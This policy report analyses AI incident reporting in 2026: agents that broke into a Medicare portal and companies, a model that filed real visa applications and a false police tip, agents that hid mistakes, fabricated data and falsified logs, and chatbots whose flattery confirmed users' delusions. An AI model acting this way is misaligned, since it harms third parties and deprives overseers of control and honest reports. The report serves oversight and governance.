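These objections give legislators a reason to look at what OpenAI left out, though none of them shows that the amendments would be bad law. On 3 August, eighteen days before OpenAI's post, the chief executive of Hugging Face had asked for a more demanding law that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. OpenAI's request reached the California legislature in the last days of its session, and at the end of November Fischer and Presta still described the state's definition of a critical safety incident as narrow.

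## Late notices to governments and the new US reporting channel

Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems and announced it before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. In three other cases from 2026, an AI agent acted on a government body's systems, and officials found out only when the developer told them. In a fourth case, Google's Gemini model broke into three companies. No government was a victim, but the case suggests how long a developer can keep such an event private.

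Fischer and Presta point out that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts, and that no breakout so far has clearly met the reporting threshold in California, New York or Illinois. The developers involved therefore mostly decided for themselves whom to tell and when.

### Australia's Medicare statistics portal

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a data portal of Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance. The agent's task was to research medical spending, and it ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)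 reconstructs the episode from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government released on 23 November after a senator requested them.

OpenAI's security team found the break-in only later, in a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs, and had documented it by 12 August. The company waited until 10 September to tell Services Australia, in an email to an address meant for security tips from the public. OpenAI wrote that a model had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, personal information or credentials.

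OpenAI has since apologised. It had wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account, but it accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

The Australian government was slow too. Services Australia has a security operations centre that works around the clock, but staff checked the public inbox only once a day. They saw the email on a Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived. They began checking the flaw on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday 15 September. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email was sent. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that relays reporting by the Guardian, adds that Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September. OpenAI had offered a briefing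 and supporting evidence in its original email, twelve days earlier.

By 24 September the breach was public. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reported Anthony Albanese's complaint about the delay. His government set up a taskforce and had agencies carry out a "rapid review". According to Information Age, the breach also gave the government more reason to introduce a dedicated AI safety law in 2027. The released messages show that during those two weeks government staff also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

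### Visa applications and a false murder tip

Anthropic was testing whether a model could fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and made it public in October.

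Another Anthropic model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia Police Department in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised what they described as a delay of roughly two months.

In both cases the government had the evidence from the first day, because the visa applications were on the State Department's website and the tip was with the police. But an incomplete application probably looks like one that a person abandoned, and police also get false tips from people. Only Anthropic could easily tell that a model had sent the applications and the tip. A company whose servers are under attack has a reason to investigate, as Hugging Face did, but a clerk who sees an odd form has almost no reason to. A government therefore depends on the developer much more to learn about actions like these, which use a public website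 in the ordinary way, than to learn about a hack.

### Google's delay over Gemini

Gemini broke into the three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and disclosed the break-ins only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

An outside laboratory ran the test, Google made the model, and the three companies owned the systems, so it is unclear who should have reported. All the state laws place the duty on the developer, but in a case like this the developer may have to rely on a contractor to learn what happened. In May, more than 400 people took part in a workshop on managing AI incidents held by the US standards agency NIST. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists coordination and responsibilities across developers, deployers and users among the issues that still need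 work.

### Where the time went

| Case | When it happened | From event to detection | From detection to notice | From notice to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agent and the Medicare portal | 19 June | 54 days | 29 days | 14 days |
| Anthropic's model and the visa applications | May and August | No date given | No date given | No date given for the notice; public in October |
| Anthropic's model and the police tip | July | About two months | Less than three weeks | About a week at most |
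| Google's Gemini and three companies | No date given | No date given | No date given | Nearly two months before Google told the public |

The Medicare figures use Australian dates and count 12 August as the day OpenAI detected the breach, although it may have done so a little earlier. The Anthropic rows are based on Hoefer and the Google row on Fischer and Presta, whose accounts are less precise.

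Only the Medicare case has enough dates for a full breakdown of the delay. News of the breach took 92 days to reach the Prime Minister's office. OpenAI took 54 days to detect the breach and waited another 29 before sending the email, and the Australian government took the last nine.

A legal deadline would have shortened the 29 days. A 72-hour rule like New York's, counted from 12 August, would have made the notice due on 15 August, 26 days before OpenAI sent it. California's 15-day limit would have made it due 14 days before OpenAI sent it. A short deadline also deals with the reason OpenAI gave for waiting, because a company with three days to report cannot finish its investigation first and has to send what it knows.

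A reporting deadline would not have shortened the 54 days because, as with the Hugging Face breach, it would have run only from discovery. For the police tip, a 72-hour rule would have saved about two weeks but would not have shortened the two months before detection. In the visa case, the model submitted forms in May and again in August. Either Anthropic had not noticed the first batch by August, which seems more likely, or it had noticed and not fixed the cause. Better monitoring in May could have prevented the later applications, which no reporting deadline could have done.

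Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that many researchers at the companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. This is a guess about unseen events. But OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because the Hugging Face incident prompted it to search its old records, and a company that doesn't search can't report breaches it hasn't found.

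If the reporting deadline runs from when a developer discovers an event, a developer with poor monitoring faces fewer deadlines than one with good monitoring, which gives developers a reason to monitor less. Counting from when the event happened would be unfair, since developers can't report events they don't know about. A more workable rule would require developers to search their records at fixed intervals and count the deadline from each search.

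Anthropic has changed its monitoring since its earlier incidents. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a real-time classifier that looks for models that aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment, or that unexpectedly gain internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It is suited to catching a break-in like the one in Australia, but it is less clear that it would catch a model that fills in a public form. If the test allowed the model to browse the web, the visit would not look like an escape, and the classifier would have to detect that the model had the wrong form.

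A deadline for telling a regulator would not necessarily have made the Gemini news public sooner. California keeps incident reports out of its public records, so Google could have met a 72-hour deadline and still said nothing in public for two months. Notifying the public would require a separate rule, as would notifying the three companies.

The government could have avoided the nine-day delay in Canberra. The most obvious remedy is a named contact who is on duty at all hours, so that developers don't have to guess where to send a notice. OpenAI could surely have found a better address than a public inbox, but any foreign company with a smaller legal department would also have to search for the right one.

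### The Super Intelligence Force

At the end of September 2026, after months of such incidents, President Donald Trump formed a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. The name follows an executive order of 29 September that directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence". Official documents from October onwards use SI to mean AI.

Trump named four officials to lead the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The others are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which regulates consumer protection and competition; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff. The group has no statutory authority or budget, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump names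 four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*.

Around the same time, Trump signed a one-page accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk. It endorses outside auditors and precautions against several kinds of danger, including unintended actions by models. Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing but did not sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and it contains no penalties or timeline.

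The visa applications became the task force's first case. Anthropic disclosed them in October, and Hoefer recounts that the task force then told developers they had to report such incidents at once and promptly repair any damage. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". They did not specify the consequences, and the task force by itself could probably do little to a company that ignored it. But its members have powers in their other jobs. Ferguson's FTC had already opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, the nonprofit that helped examine the Hugging Face breach, over agents that escaped their test environments.

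The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that it adopted a charter giving it 120 days to settle how the government should handle the technology. That period ends on 12 February 2027 if counted from the meeting. The task force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". It did not discuss new laws or rules.

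It also gave Michael the job of building a system for AI companies to give the federal government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. The system would come close to filling the gap in the state laws, because it would cover events that hurt nobody. But companies would take part only out of goodwill and fear of displeasing the administration. Both motives seem strong at the moment, but a statute would still apply if either faded, and it would make clear what companies have to report.

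### What counts as a control incident

One day after the meeting, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), contains the first federal definitions for this kind of event.

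A *control incident* occurs when one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take, and those actions compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to limit the task or maintain human oversight. The policies can be explicit or implicit, so an action can qualify even if the operator did not foresee and forbid it specifically. The definition does not require harm, or even an effect on anyone outside the company.

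A *control near miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. This threshold is lower than in ordinary usage. Under the guidance, an agent that escapes its test environment has already caused an incident, even if it does no damage. A near miss would be something earlier, such as an agent finding a gap in the network controls but not using it.

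The Medicare breach easily fits the definition of a control incident, because OpenAI's agent was supposed to research medical spending and nobody had told it to break into a server. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look a lot like one too. They would not have counted under an ordinary cybersecurity definition, because the model used the website as any applicant would. The agencies deliberately defined the term to cover more than hacking, and they mention unauthorised payments, the movement of physical machinery and messages to outsiders, a category that would include a false tip to the police.

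Gemini's case is harder to classify because a test of hacking ability normally instructs the agent to attack something. If the instructions named a practice target and the agent attacked something else, its actions were uninstructed. If the test was set up so badly that a real company appeared to be the target, the agent arguably did as it was told. But the agencies include cases in which an agent exploits a misconfiguration that a human introduced, which suggests that they would count at least some cases caused by a bad setup.

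The guidance excludes attacks by outsiders. It treats an action as instructed if it came from the operator or from "any adversarial source". Examples include prompt injection, where an attacker hides commands in a web page or document that the agent reads, and a backdoor deliberately planted in the model. The agencies reason that the computer system is the target in a cybersecurity incident, while the AI system is the source of the problem in a control incident. Existing cybersecurity rules and practices cover cases where an attacker steers the agent, and the remedy is to keep attackers out. If nobody steered it, the developer has to look for the cause in the model, its training or its instructions.

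The distinction is sound, but it may be difficult to apply in the first few days. Staff who find an agent somewhere it should not be may not know whether it read a malicious instruction, and they may need weeks of logs to find out. A company that waits to classify an incident before reporting it would lose the time that early notice is meant to gain. Michael's reporting system should have less of this problem because it is to cover hacks and jailbreaks as well as agents that act on their own.

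The word "significant" is the other weak point. The agencies tell companies to set their own criteria and severity scores, so two companies could grade the same event differently. The agencies list incident severity scores among the areas for future work. A company's first judgement of severity can also be badly wrong. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff saw suspicious scanning by agents and let the test continue.

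The agencies also differ slightly on what counts as a control incident. In its press release of 20 October, NSA (2026) described control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent, but the guidance does not require real-world impacts. A company that followed the press release could therefore not report an agent that broke through internal controls and was stopped there, which is the kind of event that came before the Hugging Face breach.

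### What companies should keep and share

The guidance sets out ten practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Much of it is ordinary security advice. It tells companies to give agents the least access they need, restrict their network connections and look for hidden channels through which agents could leave messages for each other. The agencies also advise companies to assume in their planning that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses.

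For early warning, the useful parts concern evidence and notice. NIST, NSA and CISA and the summary by Hoefer together give this list of what a company should preserve or produce:

- the evidence of the incident, including logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, the agents included;
- a reconstruction of what the agents did;
- an analysis of the root cause;
- an after-action report;
- proof that containment works again, before the agents resume.

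The company should then coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and inform the public. Companies can report both incidents and near misses to NIST, the NSA and CISA through channels the agencies have opened. Companies should also create a way for outsiders to report incidents to them, which would help an organization in Hugging Face's position that sees an attack but does not know whose agent it is.

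Tamper-resistant logs belong on the list because agents in the Hugging Face case experimented with falsifying theirs. The agencies also warn companies against relying solely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. According to Johnson, METR's president Chris Painter told Congress in October that frontier companies had come to do almost exactly that, because their test runs produce more data than people can read. A company following the agencies' advice would therefore have to decide which small part of the data its staff should read.

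The guidance also calls for executives, once informed of the risks, to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. This addresses a failure from the summer, when OpenAI's leaders handled an outage without knowing about the earlier warnings.

All of this reporting is voluntary, but a week earlier the task force had told companies that they *must* report. A developer's lawyer who reads both statements will probably conclude that the government expects a report but that no federal statute clearly requires one.

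### Candour and legal exposure

A useful incident report describes what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer observes that this information is enormously valuable for preventing the next incident, but could be just as valuable to a plaintiff, a regulator or a prosecutor. A company that expects a lawsuit therefore has reason to report late, after its lawyers have reviewed the text, and to write as little as possible about causes.

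The task force combined the two roles in October, when it asked companies for prompt and frank reports while one of its four leaders was investigating two of the companies most likely to report. The FTC's investigation also covers METR, which could make other outside researchers hesitate to examine an incident.

A common answer is a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from some legal consequences if it meets certain conditions. A narrow safe harbour might bar a regulator from using the report itself as evidence but let it act on what it learns elsewhere. A wider one might reduce or cancel the penalty for the incident. Aviation has used confidential reporting with limited protection for decades, and a later section examines how well that works.

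At a White House meeting on 12 November, task force officials recommended that federal agencies limit regulatory liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, and possibly longer. They argued that earlier enforcement standards may be outdated and may discourage companies from sharing important information. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) calls this a turnaround from the previous month's threats. The account comes from one administration official, who requested anonymity because the meeting was not public, so the exact terms are uncertain.

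As described, the relief has some gaps. It is a recommendation, so each agency would have to act on it. Federal agencies can hold back only their own enforcement, so a company could still face private lawsuits and action by state attorneys general or foreign governments. California's attorney general is already investigating the Hugging Face breach. The relief is also limited in time, and a company that reports in the eleventh month will want to know whether its report stays protected after the period ends. If it doesn't, a cautious lawyer would advise the company to assume that the report will be used later.

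On 3 December the Justice Department announced guidance on how federal prosecutors should assess the compliance programmes of companies that develop, deploy or use AI. EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that officials highlighted controls on agents, real-time monitoring of impacts and independent testing. The guidance could work well alongside a safe harbour, because credit for good monitoring encourages companies to look for problems and relief for those that report encourages them to disclose what they find.

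The main objection to a safe harbour is that a company with less to fear from an incident may spend less on preventing one. To reduce this risk, agencies could limit the protection to companies that report within 72 hours of discovery, preserve the evidence and fix the cause, and could exclude any company that knew of a danger and ignored it. Under the 72-hour condition, OpenAI would have lost its protection in the Medicare case on 15 August, so it would have had a strong reason to send a short email by then.

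It is unclear how much of the delay in these cases came from fear of liability. OpenAI said it waited because it wanted to finish its investigation. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip within a few weeks of finding it, without any promise of protection. Companies rarely admit that their lawyers delayed a disclosure, so their silence is weak evidence that liability played no part. Still, nothing in the known timelines suggests that liability relief would have saved more time than a deadline. Relief would probably improve the content of reports more than their speed, since engineers can write more freely about what went wrong if they do not expect their words to be used in court.

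*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that current rules do not reliably ensure that incidents are reported, independently investigated or used to improve safety across the industry. It notes that the public has learned of recent incidents through independent research, victims, government evaluators and AI firms' own disclosures. It recommends extending reporting to near misses and finding ways to encourage early and candid reports. GovAI's concern about investigation is a good reason to keep any safe harbour narrow. If protecting a report also kept investigators from the underlying evidence, the government would understand fewer incidents even though it heard about more.

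### OpenAI's framework for reporting misalignment

OpenAI introduced its own scheme for reporting *misalignment* on 16 September, about a month before the federal guidance. Misalignment means that a model's goals or actions diverge from what humans intend and value. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the scheme as a way for users to report such behaviour. OpenAI published six incidents of its own the same day.

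All six happened within the previous six months, in systems still under development. Agents had made up data, moved files onto the public internet without permission and hidden their mistakes from the people in charge. OpenAI said that decisions about how AI should advance must rest on evidence that people outside the leading companies can examine.

Some of these events would not be control incidents under the federal definition. An agent that invents data has done its job badly or dishonestly but has not necessarily exceeded any limit on its task, while one that puts files on the public internet without permission almost certainly has. OpenAI's category is therefore wider in one respect, and an official who wants to know how models misbehave before they cause trouble could learn more from reports of invented data than from many reports of minor security breaches.

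The framework is a company policy, however, so OpenAI decides which incidents to publish, when, and in how much detail. The company called the six incidents "concerning", but readers cannot tell whether they were the worst cases, typical ones or the easiest to explain. An official who reads the reports on OpenAI's website gets the same information as everyone else, at the same time.

The Medicare breach illustrates the limits of such a scheme. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August and emailed Services Australia about it six days before publishing the framework, but the public did not learn of it until the week after publication. There was good reason to wait, because Services Australia had confirmed the flaw in its server only on 15 September, and a public report on the 16th could have shown other attackers how to get in. A government body with an unrepaired system needs to be told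 privately, well before the public, and even an honest public register of incidents cannot do that.

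## Psychological harm among chatbot users

Psychological harm from chatbots usually has no specific date or affected system, unlike the break-ins and false submissions of 2026, which had both even when nobody noticed them for weeks. Someone who suspects that colleagues are spying on them may ask a chatbot about it every evening for two months and get a little more agreement each time. A reviewer would not see any single reply as an emergency. The person may have been unwell before the first conversation, and may never tell anyone what they came to believe.

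*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré et al., 2026) calls this kind of harm a *standing condition*, meaning a continuing harm that is spread over many people, is mild in most cases, and has no start, end or single event to report. Unlike a hazard, it is harm that is already happening. It is serious because of the total harm, but reporting rules apply to one case at a time.

SB 53 excludes psychological harm to chatbot users because it counts only single incidents. The EU AI Act has a lower threshold, serious harm to one person, but the provider would still have to know who was harmed, how badly, and that its chatbot led to the harm. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers have no measurable threshold for "serious" harm to health. The usual test of cause is whether the harm would have happened without the AI, which cannot be determined for one conversation among hundreds.

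### What the developers have measured

Developers saw the pattern first because they have access to users' conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of distress in a given week. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, checked them with clinicians, and estimated how often real conversations matched.

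Anthropic's figures come from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then graded the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales, including "reality distortion potential", the risk that a conversation leaves the user with false beliefs. A conversation is severe on this scale if the chatbot confirms a delusion or presents fabricated information. The researchers worked from grouped summaries, so they did not have to read private conversations.

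| Developer | What it counted | Rate | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | Weekly users |
| OpenAI | Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | Weekly users |
| OpenAI | Signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | Weekly users |
| Anthropic | Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% | Conversations |
| Anthropic | Signs that the user had taken on a distorted belief | 0.048% | Conversations |
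| Anthropic | Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | about 0.3% | Conversations |

The 0.07 and 0.076 per cent figures measure different things. OpenAI counted people and looked for symptoms in what they wrote, while Anthropic counted conversations and looked mainly at how the chatbot answered. OpenAI's three rates cannot be added together because some users show more than one kind of sign.

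Both companies admit that their estimates are very uncertain. OpenAI writes that its system has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases, and that its estimates may change materially. Sharma and colleagues checked their grading model against human labels and found that more than 95 per cent of its grades fell within one level of the human grade. The scale has only four levels, so many cases graded "severe" could really be "moderate", or the reverse. They regard their figures for distorted beliefs and regretted actions as a lower bound, because a user who acts on bad advice may never come back to say so.

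The study also found that moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Gomez and colleagues cite this as evidence that the problem is growing, but it is weaker than the study's other findings because it comes from a separate set of conversations, on which users had chosen to send feedback. The timing matches the release of two new Claude models, but Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to them. Different people may have started sending feedback, or users may have come to trust the chatbot with more personal matters.

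It is still unclear whether chatbots cause the distress. In the severe cases that Sharma and colleagues examined, the most common mechanism was flattery, in which the chatbot emphatically agreed with what the user already believed. Most groups of such conversations escalated as they went on. This suggests that the chatbot contributed. But the users usually sought confirmation and built on it, as one would also expect of people who were already ill. OpenAI makes the related point that symptoms of mental illness exist in every society and therefore among the users of any very popular product.

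Neither company compared its users with similar people who do not use chatbots, so their figures can't show how many people became ill, or more ill, because of a chatbot. If ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users and 0.15 per cent of them showed signs of suicidal planning, OpenAI, a private company, was encountering such signs in about 1.2 million people a week. A health ministry would want to know this even if ChatGPT had caused none of the suicidal planning.

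User complaints are unlikely to fill the gap, because users may be pleased when a chatbot confirms their delusions. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm.

### How governments found out

Governments learned about the problem mostly from deaths that families and journalists made public. Two California state senators introduced SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots, in January 2025. That April, a 16-year-old Californian, Adam Raine, died by suicide after many conversations with ChatGPT about suicide. According to Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots*, his death and press reports about Meta's chatbots holding "romantic" conversations with children brought the bill wider attention. In September, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta,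 to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. Other parents have sued, including Kristie Carrier, who is suing OpenAI after her daughter's suicide, according to rdnewsnow's *AI safety advocates say bill a good first step on regulation* (2026).

Governor Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025, two weeks before OpenAI published its estimates. The legislature therefore decided what companies must report before the most relevant public numbers were available.

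This shows in the text. Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), companies that offer companion chatbots in the state must have a protocol for conversations about suicide, which includes referring users to a crisis line. They must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. From 1 July 2027 they must send an annual report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. It contains three things:

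- how many times the company referred a user to a crisis service in the previous calendar year;
- its protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts among users;
- its protocols for stopping the chatbot from discussing suicide with the user.

The report may contain only these items. Companies must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts, but the law does not require them to report the results. Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots* notes that the law also gives no guidance on which methods are suitable. The law does not mention psychosis, mania or emotional dependence, and does not require companies to report how many users they have.

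A count of referrals is hard to interpret without a count of users. It rises if more users are suicidal, but also if the company gains users or improves its detection and refers people it used to miss. An official could easily mistake a safer product for a more dangerous one. The count will also be out of date, since the first reports will cover 2026 and the office would learn of a change in January of that year about eighteen months later.

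California has since added a second law, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026) lists its requirements for users under 18, including risk assessments, parental controls and independent audits. The audit reports are confidential, but the attorney general will publish an annual report on them from 2028, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). The audits should tell the state more about children, but the bill left SB 243's reporting section unchanged, so for adults the state will still receive only a count of referrals.

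Canada may go further. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), introduced on 10 June, would require chatbot companies to submit a "digital safety plan" to a new commission, summarising any research they have done on content, behaviour or design features of their chatbots that pose a risk of significant psychological harm. Sharma and colleagues' study would almost certainly qualify. OpenAI's estimates are less certain to qualify, because they describe the state of users and the clause concerns the chatbot. A company that does no research would have nothing to summarise. The bill was not yet law at the end of September.

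### A trigger that watches the rate

A reporting rule written for events does not work for a continuing harm. Either the harm counts as an incident, which puts the company in breach of the threshold every day and triggers constant warnings, or it does not count and goes unreported. Gomez and colleagues instead propose *tolerance-based monitoring*, an idea they take from financial regulation. A *tolerance* is a preset limit on the rate of a continuing harm, and crossing it triggers a warning. The company would report an abnormal change in the harm, such as a jump in its prevalence or severity, but would not have to report that the harm exists.

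They set out three steps, which have to come in this order.

1. Developers and regulators agree on categories of harm. OpenAI's "psychosis or mania" and Anthropic's "reality distortion potential" overlap without matching, so nobody can combine or compare them.
2. Companies measure continuously. The published figures are snapshots, one from October 2025 and one from a week in December.
3. Someone sets the tolerances. A warning might be due after a sudden spike above the baseline, after a rise that lasts for a defined period, or when a particular category of harm crosses a fixed level.

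A mistake in the paper shows why the first step matters. The paper describes OpenAI's 0.07 per cent as covering psychosis, mania or suicidal ideation, but OpenAI counted suicidal planning separately, at about twice that rate.

A tolerance needs to cover the rate as well as the number of people, as an illustrative example shows. At 800 million weekly users, 0.07 per cent is 560,000 people. If the company grows to 1.2 billion weekly users and the rate stays the same, the number rises to 840,000. An alarm set at 700,000 people would go off even though the chatbot had become no more dangerous to the average user. If the rate fell to 0.05 per cent over the same period, the number would still rise, to 600,000. If the rate rose to 0.10 per cent while the user base stayed at 800 million, the number would be 800,000, which is lower than the 840,000 reached through user growth alone.

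The rate of psychological harm among users is a better sign of a problem with the product than the number of users harmed. The number is still worth reporting because health services need it to plan crisis lines.

Tracking the rate of psychological harm among users may also help show whether a model is causing it. The mental health of a population seldom changes within a week, but a company can replace its default model overnight. If the rate jumps in the week of a new release and falls when the company withdraws it, the model is the most likely explanation. This evidence is much weaker than a clinical trial's but better than any single conversation can provide, and it would arrive while the company could still reverse the change.

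### Baselines, classifiers and changed definitions

The proposal leaves the hardest decisions to whoever runs it. Gomez and colleagues warn that if companies start monitoring before the categories are settled, each will in effect set its own baseline. A company that starts measuring after a year of unusually high harm would get a lenient baseline. Even a baseline set in good faith treats existing harm as normal. If chatbots had been worsening some users' mental health since 2023, a baseline drawn from 2026 would include those users, and only further deterioration would count.

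A regulator could reduce the problem by collecting figures from several developers and setting the baseline itself. It would have to allow for differences in how people use the products. About 8 per cent of the Claude conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for harm, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development, which made up around 40 per cent of the total. A company's overall rate would therefore rise if it attracted fewer programmers and more lonely people, even if its model answered every question as before. Setting a separate tolerance for each type of conversation would avoid that false alarm, though a government might reasonably want to know about the change in users too.

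Another difficulty is that the classifier, the automated system that decides which conversations count, makes errors. When a condition is rare, even a low error rate can greatly distort the total. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that 560,000 of 800 million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the classifier finds 90 per cent of them, or 504,000. If it also wrongly flags 0.05 per cent of the other users, it adds about 400,000 people who show no such signs. If an update raised that rate to 0.06 per cent, the reported total would grow by another 80,000, or roughly 9 per cent, even if no user's health had changed.

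Somebody outside the company therefore has to check the classifier regularly, which means reading at least some conversations between a chatbot and people in distress. The auditors could read them on the company's premises with names removed, or read only conversations from users who have consented. Sharma and colleagues published the instructions they gave to their grading model, so another developer or a regulator could run the same test on other data. But auditors will not have a perfect standard to measure against. When OpenAI had clinicians judge whether a chatbot's replies to distressed users were acceptable, the clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

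Companies will also change their definitions, often for good reasons. OpenAI says its future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones. A drop from 0.07 to 0.05 per cent could mean that fewer people were in trouble or that the definition had narrowed, and readers could not tell which. When statistical offices revise a series, they calculate the old and new versions side by side for a while. A rule could likewise require chatbot companies to report both figures for six months, explain the difference, and tell the regulator before the switch.

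Companies can also press for favorable legal definitions, and a company whose products are exempt does not need to argue about baselines. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to have state chatbot rules drafted to exempt some of their key products.

None of these problems looks fatal, but together they make a hard tolerance backed by fines a poor place to start. A company that might be fined for a rising number can lower that number by looking less carefully. A duty to measure and report in an agreed format, say every three months, would be a more sensible first step, with tolerances set once a year or two of data exists. Gomez and colleagues expect that reliable baselines will take sustained data collection, probably across several developers.

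### One warning that OpenAI did not pass on

Companies sometimes see a danger that comes from one person. One of the incidents that Gomez and colleagues examined is the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026, which they label a "failed escalation of credible risk signal". An 18-year-old killed eight people, five of them students at the local secondary school.

OpenAI's automated system had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, more than seven months earlier. Staff reviewed the account and banned it for violating the company's usage policy. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, recounts that some employees saw signs of possible real-world violence and urged the company to alert the police. OpenAI decided that the messages did not meet its policy's threshold of "credible and imminent planning", and no Canadian law required the company to report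 them.

OpenAI told police about the account after the attack. The next day, it did not mention the account at a prearranged meeting with provincial officials, according to 1130 NewsRadio's *Tumbler Ridge school shooter ChatGPT account banned*. Federal ministers called the company to a meeting later that month. Two days after that meeting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had loosened its criteria for referring accounts to police some months earlier, because a user may plan violence without stating the target, means and date. The letter said OpenAI would have referred the shooter's account under the new criteria. It also disclosed that the shooter had opened a second account after the ban, which OpenAI discovered only after police released the shooter's name, and promised Canadian police a direct contact.

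Gomez and colleagues' criteria would have excluded the Tumbler Ridge case, on the grounds that ChatGPT was a channel through which someone might have detected the danger and not a cause of it. That judgement now looks doubtful, because press reports in September alleged that ChatGPT had coached the shooter (Canadian Press, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026). If the reports are right, ChatGPT also contributed to the shooting.

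The law could require chatbot companies to alert the police. CIPPIC argues that an industry managing serious public risks should not choose its own reporting threshold, and compares chatbot companies with banks, which must by law flag suspicious transactions. The comparison has some force, because no outside authority had a say when OpenAI set the threshold in 2025, judged the case against it, and later replaced it.

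The harm done by a duty to report users who plan attacks to the police depends on how many innocent people would be reported. No public figure exists for how many chatbot users plan attacks, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose 80 of 800 million weekly users are planning one, and a classifier finds 72 of them while wrongly flagging one in every 100,000 of the rest. Without human review, the police would receive about 8,000 false reports along with the 72 real ones. The people wrongly reported would include novelists, people venting after an argument and teenagers making jokes. Human review would remove most of the false reports, but the reviewers would be reading private conversations, and each mistake they missed could send armed officers to an innocent person's home.

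A broad reporting duty could also do less visible harm, because people may stop telling chatbots about violent or suicidal thoughts if they expect the police to find out, and some of them tell nobody else. On OpenAI's estimate, a duty that covered suicidal planning would produce over a million reports a week worldwide. Nearly all suicide cases seem better directed to a crisis line than to the police.

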